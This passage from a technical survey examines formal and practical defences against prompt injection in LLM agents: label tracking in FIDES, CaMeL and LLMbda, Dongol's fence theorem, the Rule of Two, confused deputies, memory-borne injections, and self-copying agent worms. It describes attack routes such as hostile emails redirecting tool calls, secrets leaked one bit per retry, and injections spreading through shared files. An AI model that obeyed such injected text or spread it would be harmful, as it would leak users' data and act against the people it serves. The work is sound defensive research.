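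Costa and colleagues chose the weaker property because, they argue, noninterference would in effect forbid any publicly visible call after the agent had read a secret. Garby and colleagues credit FIDES in one passage with a noninterference theorem for its fixed loop, but elsewhere they describe its confidentiality guarantee as explicit secrecy, as Costa and colleagues do.

In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES with its checks off. With the checks on, none succeeded against either agent. These counts exclude some runs that AgentDojo scored as successful attacks but that Costa and colleagues judged harmless on inspection, such as those in which the policy had blocked the call. The checks alone were therefore enough to stop the attacks, and hiding data in variables mainly helped the agent keep working under them. Microsoft's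 *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced the release of FIDES in the company's Agent Framework in May.

### A theorem for agents that write code

Garby and colleagues built LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. It is a lambda calculus, a language in which programs consist of functions, with added operations for conversations with a model. A program can send a message and receive a reply, clear a conversation, or copy one and later discard the copy. The reply may be code, which the program then runs. A programmer can therefore create a quarantined model in a few lines, without a special architecture, by copying the conversation, clearing the copy and asking the question there.

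Every value and every conversation has a label. A conversation's label is the join of the labels of everything sent to it. Code written by the model runs under the label of the conversation that produced it, and nothing the code computes can have a less restrictive label. Hostile text might cause the model to write any program, but the results would still be labelled untrusted.

The main theorem is that every program in the language, including one that generates and runs code, satisfies termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference. The proof uses a second way of running programs, which exists only in the proof and replaces a computation with a dummy value as soon as the computation's label rises above what the observer may see.

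1. Skipping a computation can never prevent a run from finishing, so each visible outcome is at least as likely as in the real run.
2. Two inputs that look the same to the observer give identical results, because the skipped parts were the only difference between them.
3. The probabilities still add up to at most 1.

The imaginary run's probabilities therefore serve as ω in the definition of compatibility.

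Garby and colleagues checked the proof in Lean. The interpreter that runs the agents is also written in Lean, and they proved that its results have the same distribution as in the theorem. Cedar's live engine has no such proof. They say their interpreter is the first program for running a language-model agent to have computer-checked security theorems proved about it.

The proof still depends on things outside Lean. The code that sends each request to the model provider is unverified. The interpreter theorem also assumes that each reply depends only on the conversation so far, which would be false if the provider's model remembered earlier conversations. The theorems treat tools and data sources as part of the program, whereas a real mail server is a separate system. Garby and colleagues list this last point as a limitation.

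The theorem also cannot show whether a policy protects the right thing. In one example, a user asks an agent to send a meeting reminder to Bob, whose address the agent has to find in an email. Text planted in that email made an ordinary agent send a cancellation. In LLMbda, the planner wrote the subject and body before anything read the email, and the agent sent the correct reminder. But the rule for sending checks only the subject and body, so a hostile email could still change the recipient. The imaginary firm worries most about who receives customer records, so it needs a rule that checks the recipient instead.

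### Two gaps in CaMeL's tracking

Garby and colleagues found two kinds of influence that CaMeL's labels miss. One comes from code that does not run. Suppose a plan sets a public flag to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if a customer's balance is below a limit. If the program makes the change, CaMeL labels the flag secret, because the balance decided its value. If the program skips the change, CaMeL has no change to label, so the flag stays public even though "yes" now reveals that the balance is not below the limit. An email that depends on the flag can then pass CaMeL's check. This limitation of monitors that follow only the steps that run has been known since the 1970s.

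In LLMbda, the conversation is the state that a program can change, and a run stops if code in a branch that depends on secret data tries to add to a public conversation. Stopping can itself reveal a bit of information, which the theorem allows.

The other gap is that such a leak can be repeated. CaMeL's interpreter runs inside an ordinary Python loop that retries after a failure. A secret can affect whether the check stops an attempt, but the loop has no labels, so the next attempt starts as though no secret had affected it. At one bit per attempt, twenty attempts could distinguish more than a million values. CaMeL censors the error messages that pass through the loop, which may reduce the leak but gives no formal guarantee.

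A hostile ticket cannot rewrite the plan, because the planner never reads the ticket, so it could exploit these gaps only if the plan already had the wrong shape. The gaps therefore matter most when the planner makes a mistake or has been compromised. LLMbda's theorem covers those cases too, as long as the plan never relabels untrusted data as trusted, the data sources have correct labels, and every sensitive tool has a check.

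Closing the second gap created a practical problem. In LLMbda the retry loop is inside the language, so a failed attempt that had read untrusted data would make every later attempt untrusted. Garby and colleagues' agent instead tests its code on invented data until the code runs or the agent runs out of attempts, then writes the plan for the real account.

### The banking benchmark

Garby and colleagues tested this agent on AgentDojo's banking tasks. They combined 16 tasks with nine attacks and ran each of the 144 pairs three times with each of three models, for a total of 1,296 attacked runs. Two attacks succeeded. They also reran CaMeL on two of the models, with and without its policy checks. The table leaves out the attacked CaMeL runs that did not finish.

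| System | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMbda agent, checks on | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| LLMbda agent, checks on | Qwen3.7-plus | 36 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| LLMbda agent, checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL, checks off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, checks on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
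| CaMeL, checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

The LLMbda agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its checks off. However, there were only 16 distinct tasks and the 95% confidence intervals extend roughly 20 percentage points either way, so a sizeable difference could have gone unnoticed. The LLMbda agent's advantage over CaMeL with checks on probably comes partly from looser rules, since it enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and its plans may relabel untrusted data as trusted.

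The low attack rate is also limited evidence that labels help. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needs a tool call that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, so writing the plan first is generally enough to defeat it. The other 47 pairs test the labels better. The LLMbda agent failed in two of 423 runs on those pairs, but CaMeL with its checks off failed in only three of 282, so the benchmark can show little benefit from labels. The main reason to use them is that the theorem also covers attacks nobody has tried.

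### Endorsement reopens a path

Endorsement is an explicit decision to treat untrusted data as trusted. Both successful attacks on the LLMbda agent exploited an endorsement. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, so the plan endorsed the file's contents, which the attacker had replaced. Without endorsement, the check blocks both the attack and the user's genuine request. When Garby and colleagues removed endorsement, the number of tasks completed out of 48 fell from 36 to 30 with Qwen and from 31 to 26 with MiMo.

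The imaginary firm needs endorsement too. An issue based on a customer's ticket is untrusted, so a strict check would stop the coding agent from acting on it. The engineer's approval that F-1 requires serves as the endorsement, but the theorem offers no protection if the engineer wrongly approves a change.

LLMbda narrows the opening in several ways. Its theorem still holds for confidentiality however a program uses endorsement, so a hostile ticket could not use an endorsement to send Ana's record to someone else. An endorsement has no effect in code that runs under an untrusted label, so hostile text cannot endorse itself. Each endorsement also appears explicitly in the plan, so an auditor can list them all. This may be the most useful property for the firm, because an auditor could not list relaxations built into the tracking rules.

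A program can also limit what it endorses. If the quarantined model must sort each ticket into one of eight fault types, the ticket's text can affect only which of the eight the model picks, which is log₂ 8 = 3 bits of influence. FIDES offers the same option through its type labels, although Costa and colleagues did not use it in their tests. The number of bits does not measure harm, since a single yes or no may decide whether a customer gets a refund. The limit also does not help with account numbers and payment amounts, which have too many possible values. Garby and colleagues argue that trust in such values rests on the user's decision to delegate, as when someone asks an agent to pay the bill in a particular file.

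### Wrong labels and wrong answers

Each theorem assumes that the labels on incoming data are correct. The firm might label its whole customer database trusted because only its own systems write to it. But those systems store names and delivery notes that customers type, so a hostile instruction in a delivery note would enter as trusted text. To prevent this, the firm would have to label each field separately, based on who could have written its contents.

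Costa and colleagues had to make similar choices about labels. They listed an email's sender and recipients as its readers, while noting that people may have shared it more widely. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in AgentDojo targets it. This gives a clear baseline, but they knew where the attacks would be when they set the labels, and a firm would not. No attacks succeeded, which shows that the checks work when the labels are correct, but not how often labels would be correct in real use.

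Labels can also be lost as data moves. Li and colleagues point out that tracking requires every transformation to preserve the label, and that agents repeatedly pass data through opaque tools. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a similar loss between agents, where one agent's untrusted output reaches another as a trusted request.

The defenders propose labelling data by its origin rather than judging its content. Costa and colleagues suggest basing labels on facts that an attacker cannot easily fake, such as a sender's address that the mail server has authenticated. They also mention relabelling a document as trusted after a classifier finds no injection in it, but warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee.

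A system that labels all its data correctly can still depend on a model's judgement when it releases that data. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, which labels personal records by owner and checks every attempt to write or share data outside the agent's conversation. A separate model call then decides whether the proposed output would disclose a protected record. An attacker can't prevent the check from running, but the model call can still give the wrong answer. In the paper's tests, FlowSeal leaked between 0 and 3.3% of sensitive items, depending on the attack, and the agent completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% under the best alternative.

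Untrusted text may corrupt an answer without causing any forbidden call. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary, which the agent then sends as planned. A hostile ticket at the firm could produce a misleading issue in the same way. A stricter rule could require the content of a message to be trusted as well, but then the support agent could no longer send replies based on what customers write. Garby and colleagues treat such cases as a limit of information-flow control, because the labels record where text came from and not whether it is true. They note that one of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's own evaluation was also such a case, a payment that followed a document's instructions. CaMeL's designers had placed it outside their threat model.

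### The cost of strict checks

Costa and colleagues measured how many ordinary AgentDojo tasks GPT-4o completed, with no attack under way.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, checks off | Ordinary agent, checks on | FIDES, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack messaging | 93% | 20% | 48% |

FIDES recovers some of the task completion lost to the checks, except in travel, where the policy already allows many of the tools to run on untrusted data. Many of the blocked banking tasks again require the agent to follow instructions in a file. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found that most defences cannot support such tasks, in which the right action depends on what the agent reads.

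Better models will probably reduce the losses caused by model mistakes. Some of FIDES's failures came from GPT-4o confusing variable names or making unnecessary calls. When run with o1, a stronger model from the same period, and with the checks off, FIDES came within 6.3 percentage points of the ordinary agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* expects CaMeL's loss to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. Both GPT-4o and o1 are now old, so the figures in the table probably overstate what a current model would lose to such mistakes. But a better model still cannot complete a task that the policy forbids, and CaMeL's drop to 18 of 48 banking tasks occurred with models from 2025 and 2026.

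Another approach is to judge each tool call separately. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) points out that an agent told to send Alice a report may learn the file's identifier only from an untrusted search result. Its system, SARA, lets such data fill in the details of a task the user requested, but not add a new recipient or action. In its four main tests, at most 0.63% of attacks succeeded. However, SARA relies on a model to interpret text, so its security is measured rather than proven.

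A property other than noninterference may also be worth proving, because some useful agents disclose private data by design. For example, an assistant might share its user's free times with anyone who requests a meeting. This violates noninterference even if the assistant never obeys an injected instruction, so *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* counts only the leaks that an injection adds.

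## Proofs based on withdrawing tools after untrusted content is read

Noninterference rules out an assistant that shares its user's free times on request. The user could write a policy that permits this disclosure, but every new task would need another policy. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (November 2026), Brijesh Dongol of the University of Surrey avoids the need for separate policies by using the task as the policy. An injection counts as a breach only if it makes the task reveal something it could not have revealed otherwise.

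### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

Dongol's agents follow a plan, a list of steps that a trusted program fixes from the user's request before the agent reads any untrusted text. A gateway allows or denies each tool call. The reference agent runs the same plan through the same gateway, but its model never obeys untrusted text and uses it only as data, for instance to decide whether an email is a meeting request.

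An agent leaks a pair of secrets (s₁, s₂) if an attacker can write the same content in two runs, one with each secret, and observe different results. It is relatively secure if, for every pair of secrets:

the agent leaks (s₁, s₂) implies the reference leaks (s₁, s₂)

Both agents must start with the same stored data, but the attacker may write different content to the reference. Suppose Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. A stranger's email doesn't request a meeting, but an instruction hidden in it makes the agent send the calendar. The agent is still relatively secure, because the stranger could have obtained the calendar by asking for a meeting. If the agent also holds a password reset code and an injection makes it send that code, the agent is not relatively secure, because no email would make the reference send it.

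This definition can be too permissive. For example, a plan might let a stranger guess a customer's PIN and return whether the guess is right. For any two PINs, some guess would distinguish them, so under this definition an injection that reveals the whole PIN at once adds no new leak. Dongol therefore also defines a uniform version, which rejects this example because the content sent to the reference cannot depend on the secrets.

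Relative security can make a review easier, because the reviewer can check the plan's intended disclosures without considering every possible injection. If the reference reveals at most the calendar, any agent that is secure relative to the reference also reveals at most the calendar.

### The fence theorem

In one of Dongol's examples, an agent looks up Alice's account number, reads an email and shows her a summary. The agent also has a tool for fetching web pages, which the plan never uses. An injected instruction can make the agent fetch an address that contains the account number, which sends the number to whoever runs the site.

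A fence prevents this by withdrawing the fetch tool when the agent reads the email. The model can still attempt the call, but the gateway denies it. The fence theorem generalises the example to every plan, under these conditions:

1. A trusted program runs the plan, and the model cannot skip or change its steps.
2. Every tool call and every read of untrusted text goes through the gateway, which handles them one at a time.
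3. At the first untrusted read, the gateway withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could call.
4. No trusted input, such as a later message from the user, gives any of those tools back.
5. Each obeyed instruction causes a single call, and the agent does not store the result.
6. The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, so its timing cannot depend on a secret or on the gateway's answers.
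7. The attacker sees the content and order of the calls that reach tools visible to them, but not refused calls or the time between calls.

The agent is then relatively secure on every run that ends. This also holds for endless runs, such as a loop that handles one email after another, if the model cannot keep following injected instructions forever.

The proof follows the agent and its reference side by side and maintains one fact throughout:

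untrusted text is in the model's context ⟹ the gateway has withdrawn every injectable tool

1. At the start, the context contains no untrusted text, so there is nothing to obey.
2. The first untrusted read puts text into the context and withdraws the tools in the same step.
3. If the model then makes an injected call, the gateway denies it. The agent stays at the same point in its plan, and the reference waits.
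4. When the agent takes a planned step, the reference takes the same step and gets the same answer, because both gateways are in the same state.

Every run of the agent therefore matches a reference run with the same secrets, attacker content and visible calls, which also proves the uniform version. The attacker may choose which text the model obeys, at which steps, and which secrets go into the call. Under these conditions, the result therefore holds however the injected text is worded and however readily the model obeys it.

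A gateway that denied every call would also be relatively secure, so a firm has to check separately that its agent can still do its work. Without the single-call condition, an injected instruction could write the secret over a stored value that the plan later sends, and the secret would leave in a legitimate call. Dongol proves a second theorem for injected programs with several steps, but it requires that the programs run in a sandbox that discards their changes and that the fence cover reads as well as calls.

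### Where the fence has to stand

Relative security comes from research on processors that can leak data because they run instructions ahead of time. In a processor, a barrier just before the leaking code can be enough to stop the leak, but an injection adds its own leaking call, which the model may make at any point after reading the injection. Dongol compares three plans in which the agent itself asks the gateway to withdraw its email tool.

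| Fence | When the plan withdraws the email tool | What an injected call can send |
|---|---|---|
| Late | After reading the email and then a secret | The secret |
| Middle | After reading the email, before reading the secret | Private data already in memory |
| Early | Before reading the email | Nothing |

The middle fence protects the secret the plan is about to read, but not private data the agent may already hold from an earlier session. The injection can send that data before the fence takes effect.

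When an agent handles one request after another, a new request may restore the email tool while a stranger's text from an earlier request is still in the context. The model may then follow instructions in that text. The gateway can safely restore the tool at the start of a new session, provided that nothing the model retained from untrusted content carries over.

### Approving a tool or an exact call

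Approval lets an agent act after it has read untrusted text. In another of Dongol's examples, the agent reads an email, Alice approves a reply, and the agent sends it. If her approval applies to the next call to the email tool, whatever that call contains, an injected call can use the approval first. The attacker then receives private data, and the gateway denies Alice's reply because her approval has already been used.

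If Alice approves the exact message instead, the gateway allows an injected call only if it would send that same message. Every reply she approves goes out, and nothing else does. The proof covers every injection that makes email calls, provided that the model eventually stops following the injection. An attacker who can time the messages may still learn whether the private data equals the approved reply, because the injected call then sends the reply one step early.

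The imaginary firm's policy F-1 requires this kind of approval for production changes, so an injected call could not use an engineer's approval for something else.

### What the 25 verdicts cover

Of the 25 small agents Dongol analyses, ten are secure, nine leak, and the verdict on the other six depends on what the attacker sees or how the model behaves. Isabelle/HOL, a proof checker like Lean, checked the whole development of about 31,600 lines. Claude Code helped generate the theorems and proofs. The checking rules out errors of logic, but it cannot show that a deployed agent matches the formal model.

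Many of the secure verdicts cover only the attacks in the example. One agent is allowed to fetch only one approved newsletter address, and it is secure against the two injected emails that Dongol models. A different injection could make it try to fetch the approved address if a secret has one value and a forbidden address if it has another. An attacker who sees whether the fetch happens would then learn the secret's value.

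Refusals can also leak private information. If an agent's private setting determines whether it may use an internal tool, an error message that names the refused tool reveals that setting to an attacker, while a silent refusal reveals nothing. A defence that only marks untrusted text and tells the model not to obey it also fails, unless one assumes that the model complies.

Even removing a tool can make a secure agent insecure. Suppose an agent's plan is to email a secret to an outsider, and an injection can make it send the same secret to that outsider through a web request. The injection reveals nothing new, because the outsider would receive the secret anyway. If the firm withdraws only the email tool, the outsider no longer receives the secret without an injection, so the web request becomes a new leak. An auditor therefore has to repeat the analysis after any change to the tools.

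### What the theorem leaves out

Dongol excludes several subjects from the paper's scope:

- hijacking that leaks nothing, such as an injected payment
- systems of several agents
- side channels
- guarantees about how likely or how large a leak is
- malicious instructions in tool descriptions
- tools whose reply depends on the call, such as a search engine run by the attacker
- mistakes by the planner
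- agents whose model chooses every call as it goes, since there is no fixed plan for a reference to follow

An appendix does model one form of poisoned tool description, treating the descriptions as untrusted text that the agent reads first. A fence therefore closes at the start of the session, and the plan can then use only tools that the injection is assumed unable to call.

Dongol's follow-up, *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, addresses hijacking. Its main property, relative integrity, requires that an agent under an attacker's influence do only what the reference could also do, given the same trusted inputs.

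| What the invoice makes the agent do | Could some invoice make the reference do the same? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the stated amount to the stated account | Yes | accepted |
| Redirect the payment to the attacker | Yes, if it named the attacker as the payee | accepted |
| Make a second payment to the attacker | No | rejected |
| Delete an email | No | rejected |

The redirected payment passes because the plan takes the payee from any invoice. No comparison with a reference that follows the same plan can reveal this flaw in the plan. A harmful request would pass in the same way if the firm's coding agent made whatever change was requested in an issue.

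The fence theorem extends to relative integrity under the same conditions, which closes the hijacking gap for fenced agents. It also extends to a stricter property, relative robustness, which requires the reference to reproduce a leak and the accompanying actions in the same runs. In an invented example, a support desk's model checks whether a customer's email contains the right credential, and a hostile email gets it to accept without one. An email with the right credential would have obtained the same order details, so the attack violates neither relative security nor relative integrity. It does violate relative robustness, because the same hostile email works for every customer, and no single email would work for all of them against the reference.

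The weakness also occurs with real models. In Tensor Trust, an online game, players write prompts that tell a model to grant access only to someone who supplies a secret code. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* replays recorded games in which a single input opened 43 accounts. Players had tried that input on 77 suitable defences, and Dongol selected the 43 on which it worked. The repair is to have ordinary software, rather than the model, check whether the supplied code matches the secret one.

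### What remains unproved for the support agent

The firm's support agent chooses its tool calls as it goes, so the fence theorem does not apply to it. The firm could rewrite the agent to follow a fixed plan. The ticket system identifies customers by their login, so the plan could look up the customer before the agent reads the ticket's text.

| Operation | When the plan needs it | With a fence at the ticket |
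|---|---|---|
| Look up the customer | Before reading the ticket | allowed |
| Email an acknowledgement | Before reading the ticket | allowed |
| Email an answer | After reading the ticket | denied |
| Write an issue | After reading the ticket | denied |

In the access graph, this fence removes the arrows from the support agent to email and the issue tracker, but only once the ticket arrives. The agent could still show staff a draft answer, as long as displaying it does not load an image or cause any other effect that an outsider can see. If the customer record contains notes that customers typed, looking it up is also an untrusted read, so the fence has to close before the lookup.

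Customers would no longer receive answers unless a person sent them. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* reaches the same conclusion about its own support desk, where a fence satisfies every property but prevents the desk from serving anyone. In a banking task from AgentDojo, a fence blocks both the injected payment and the legitimate bill payment. A list of approved payees blocks less legitimate work, although an injection could still cause an approved biller to be paid twice.

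A fence would also stop the coding agent from changing production, so approval of each exact change suits that agent better. Even if each agent were secure separately, that would not prove the pair secure, because the theorem covers one agent at a time and Dongol notes that relative security does not carry over when parts are combined. For example, the summarising agent is secure with only its inbox or only its fetch tool, but it leaks when it has both.

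*Trident* (2026) tests tasks that a fixed plan handles badly because the text the agent reads determines what to do next. No attack succeeded against CaMeL, but in 574 runs its policy denied a call that carried no value from the attacker. Trident itself lets the plan change, and it completed between 22.0% and 41.4% of the attacked runs on the 18 tasks where the content determines which actions to take.

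For some tasks, the dual-LLM pattern lets a firm's agents do more of their work than withdrawing tools does. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026), web agents using this pattern completed about as many tasks as they did without a defence, at up to 1.84 times the cost. The fence theorem does not cover this pattern, which can still leak through the quarantined model's answers.

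### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Most firms will not formally prove anything about their agents, but they can list what each agent has access to. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, advised users never to combine private data, untrusted content and external communication. Almost any outgoing connection counts as external communication, including loading an image or offering the user a link to click. Willison doubted that filters could make the combination safe, because even if a filter catches 95% of attacks, an attacker can keep trying.

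Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent at most two of three properties within a session: processing untrusted input (A), having access to sensitive systems or private data (B), and changing state or communicating externally (C). An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions.

| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Harm it is meant to prevent | Theft of private data | The most serious effects of injection, including unwanted changes |
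| Support agent | Has all three, so the firm should not build it this way | Has all three, so it needs supervision |
| Coding agent | Passes, if its issues contain no private data | Has all three, so it needs supervision |

The coding agent shows why the wider rule matters. It has no listed way to send data out, so it passes Willison's trifecta test, yet a hostile issue could still make it break the live service. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) acknowledges this gap and calls Meta's rule the best practical advice available.

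An agent that follows the Rule of Two can still do harm. Willison (simonw, 2025) objected that Meta's diagram labels as safe an agent that reads untrusted input and can change state. A browsing agent without private data could, for example, submit unwanted forms on public websites. An agent that reads untrusted input and can access private data or sensitive systems (properties A and B) can still give its user false information. Meta lists misinformation, spam and users who confirm warnings without reading them among the remaining problems.

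Meta also allows an agent to change configuration during a session. It might browse the web with no access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before opening internal systems. This resembles the middle fence, so anything private that the agent already holds is exposed while it browses. In Meta's research assistant example, that includes the user's initial prompt. The agent would also have to lose the ability to change the internal systems, or it would end up with all three properties.

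Both rules are stricter than relative security in some cases. The assistant that answers meeting requests reads strangers' emails, has access to a private calendar and sends messages. Willison's rule forbids this combination and Meta's requires supervision, but Dongol's comparison accepts the calendar disclosure. Apart from Meta's allowance for switching, the rules also don't account for the order of events, so simply counting capabilities would rule out the fenced summariser that Dongol proves secure.

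The Rule of Two would probably require a person to approve every reply the support agent sends, which defeats the purpose of running it overnight. Meta concedes that background processes are hard to fit into the rule. It does let an agent with properties A and B email trusted recipients without approval, but the support agent's reply to a hostile ticket goes to the attacker who wrote it. Fixing the recipient is therefore not enough, because the ticket could make the agent look up another customer's record and include it in the reply. The firm's software would have to restrict both the lookup and the recipient to the customer who logged in, and start a fresh session for each ticket. An attacker could then get little more than their own record by email, but could still make the agent write a misleading issue for the coding agent to read.

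## Injected instructions that pass between sessions, agents and organisations

The firm could prove that its support agent and its coding agent are each secure, and a hostile ticket could still change production. Suppose label tracking guards both agents. The support agent turns a ticket into an issue and labels it untrusted, but the tracker has no field for the label and stores only the text. The coding agent's software treats everything in the tracker as trusted, because only the firm's own accounts can write there. Both systems enforce their rules correctly, but the theorem for the coding agent holds only if incoming data is labelled correctly, and this issue arrives without its label.

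Zheng and Yang (2026), in *CONTINUITY*, prove a general version of this. Let E and E′ be two records that differ only in a field that a later decision D needs, and let q be a transfer that leaves the field out. Then:

q(E) = q(E′), but D(E) ≠ D(E′)

The coding agent receives the same issue whether an engineer or a hostile customer was behind it. Unless it can learn the origin from a source it trusts, it must refuse the instructions in both cases or risk obeying the hostile customer. A better model could not tell the two cases apart because its input would be identical in both, just as a better auditor cannot distinguish two histories with identical records.

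Checking each action separately also doesn't guarantee that the system as a whole follows its policy. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that may tell colleagues when its user is free, but whose offers must not depend on why the user is busy. Suppose the assistant offers Tuesday if a busy slot is an ordinary meeting and Thursday if it is a confidential interview. Each offer is permitted, and only comparing a run of each case shows that the offer depends on the reason the user is busy.

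Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that examines one run at a time, and never raises a false alarm, catches no violation of this kind. The violation is a disagreement between runs, so each run is compliant on its own. A single-run monitor can therefore prevent such leaks only by also blocking some harmless runs. Nine language models almost always approved a constructed violation when they judged it action by action, but flagged it when they saw both runs.

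### The confused deputy

Even if every label is preserved, the production system may receive only a valid credential. Hardy named this problem the confused deputy in 1988. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells the original example, in which a compiler had permission to write usage statistics in a protected directory. A user without that permission asked the compiler to save debugging output under the name of the billing file in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the file.

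*Proof-of-Continuity* defines a confused deputy by four conditions:

1. The user lacks a permission.
2. The deputy has it.
3. The user sends the deputy a request.
4. The deputy uses the permission as a result.

At the firm, the customer is the user and the coding agent is the deputy. The production system accepts a change that began with a ticket because the coding agent's credential is genuine. The support agent adds to the confusion by relaying the request, which makes it appear to come from inside the firm. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes the same weakness in chains of agents, where one agent may accept another's summary without checking what authority is behind it.

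The four conditions also fit a genuine fault report that leads to a repair. According to *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), an injection differs because the agent, though authorised, uses its authority in a way nobody intended, which credentials alone cannot reveal. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore uses two separate graphs, one of who passed authority to whom and one of where content came from, and checks each tool call against both. For a production change, the first graph might lead back to an engineer's grant of authority and the second to a customer's ticket. The engineer should see the second graph before approving the change.

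### Text stored for a later session

What an agent stores in one session can mislead it in a later one. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and keep its details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number and a hidden instruction. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. The hidden instruction could change the agent's plan, and even a correct plan could send the money to the attacker because the stored account number is the attacker's.

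Their system, SPA, handles each request in four steps:

1. A planning model writes the complete plan before any tool runs. It sees descriptions of earlier results, but not their contents.
2. A checker follows the labels through the plan, including its branches. If an untrusted value decides whether a step runs, that step counts as untrusted too.
3. If a tool call breaks a rule, SPA rejects the whole plan and does not ask for another, so an attacker cannot learn or steer anything through repeated attempts.
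4. Otherwise, a fixed program runs the plan exactly as written and stores each result with its label.

When a later plan retrieves a result, the result keeps its old label. An account number labelled untrusted on Monday is still untrusted on Tuesday, so a rule that requires a trusted payee blocks the payment.

AgentDojo resets the agent after each task, so it cannot test whether an injected instruction carries over to later tasks. Girrens and Wang split its 97 tasks into sequences of two to five requests, which they call AgentDojo-MQ, and ran them with GPT-5.4-nano.

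| Version of SPA | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No label checks, planner sees stored contents | 65.9% | 0.6% |
| No label checks, planner sees descriptions only | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Label checks, planner sees descriptions only | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Label checks stopped about 45% of runs, mostly because a legitimate task needed untrusted data for a consequential action. Their security benefit is much less clear than this disruption, since attacks rarely succeeded even when the planner could read everything in memory. Girrens and Wang say that the attack they used barely tests stored injections. They also report two "successes" against the full system in which SPA had already rejected the plan. The full system's attack success rate was 0.2%, so those two may be the only ones. These attack rates therefore add little to the argument for labelled memory, which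 rests on SPA's design.

Files also need lasting labels. *Flowsh* (2026), a command line for agents, stores labels in the file system's record of each file, so a label survives the session and applies under every name the file has. But programs outside the agent's sandbox can change those labels, and *Flowsh* relies on them not doing so.

A firm also needs a rule for memory that arrives without labels. In Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design from the network company Cloudflare, a policy classifies restored memory and transferred inputs before the agent receives any credentials or tools. If the policy cannot classify them, the agent starts with restricted access or does not start at all. This would prevent a new session from removing a restriction while text from the old session is still present.

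### Spread from one agent to another

A stored instruction becomes harder to remove if agents copy it into what they write. According to *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), two projects from 2024 demonstrated such copying. In Morris II, self-copying instructions spread through applications built on language models, and in Prompt Infection they passed directly between models.

In the newest experiments, the AI assistants could not contact each other. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), each simulated user had a personal assistant with private memory, and the users exchanged files as part of their work. The researchers planted one hostile file in groups of 3 to 12 assistants, and three in groups of 30. An assistant counts as reached if its memory retained the attacker's goal.

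| Model | Assistants reached, small groups | Small-group runs that got past the first assistant | Assistants reached, groups of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 57% | 60–80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 67% | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 92% | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 93% | 90–100% |

These rates are for attacks tuned to each model, and tuning took a lot of work for the stronger ones. The attack on GPT-5.6 Luna needed 4,002 development jobs. The researchers stopped tuning the one for Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs, when about a fifth of runs got past the first assistant. This version of the attack also needs assistants that can contact an outside server, so strict limits on outgoing connections would block it.

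Clearing an assistant's memory does not end an outbreak, because the next hostile file can start it again. In one run, a single file kept reaching new assistants for 41 time steps and accounted for 22 of the 30 infections. Screening memory before the assistant saves it looks more promising. A classifier flagged every infected memory from the main attack and wrongly flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones. However, nobody had tuned the attack to evade the classifier.

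*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) is more reassuring, describing the risk as real but currently limited. The researchers gave one of six coding agents an idea to spread and measured how many of the others adopted it. A harmful idea spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Harmless ideas spread more easily. A brief warning in their instructions made the agents almost immune.

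The two studies tested different attacks, so their results don't contradict each other. *Mind Viruses* looked at ideas that agents spread openly by persuasion, whereas *Share-Borne AI Virus* tuned hidden instructions until they survived being passed on. Adding the warning takes almost no effort, so a firm may as well do it, but it doesn't guarantee protection against a better attack.

OpenAI has also found self-copying instructions in its own testing, according to *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026). The company disclosed on 25 September that simulated agents had copied injections into their own emails and files. It saw no effect outside the simulation.

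Only shared files linked the assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, so an access graph of direct messages alone would have shown no connection between them.

### Permissions that cross organisations

The delivery company runs its own agent and cannot see the firm's labels. Suppose the support agent may ask that agent to redirect parcels. The company needs evidence that the firm authorised the request, which a chain of delegation tokens can provide. *SentinelAgent* (2026) gives a definition: the chain starts with a person, each recipient is the next sender, and every token contains a hash of the one before it. Other schemes, such as *AIP* (2026), let each holder pass on a narrower permission but never a wider one. If Sᵢ is the set of actions that token i permits, then:

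S₀ ⊇ S₁ ⊇ S₂ ⊇ …

A redirection might produce this invented chain.

| From | To | Permission |
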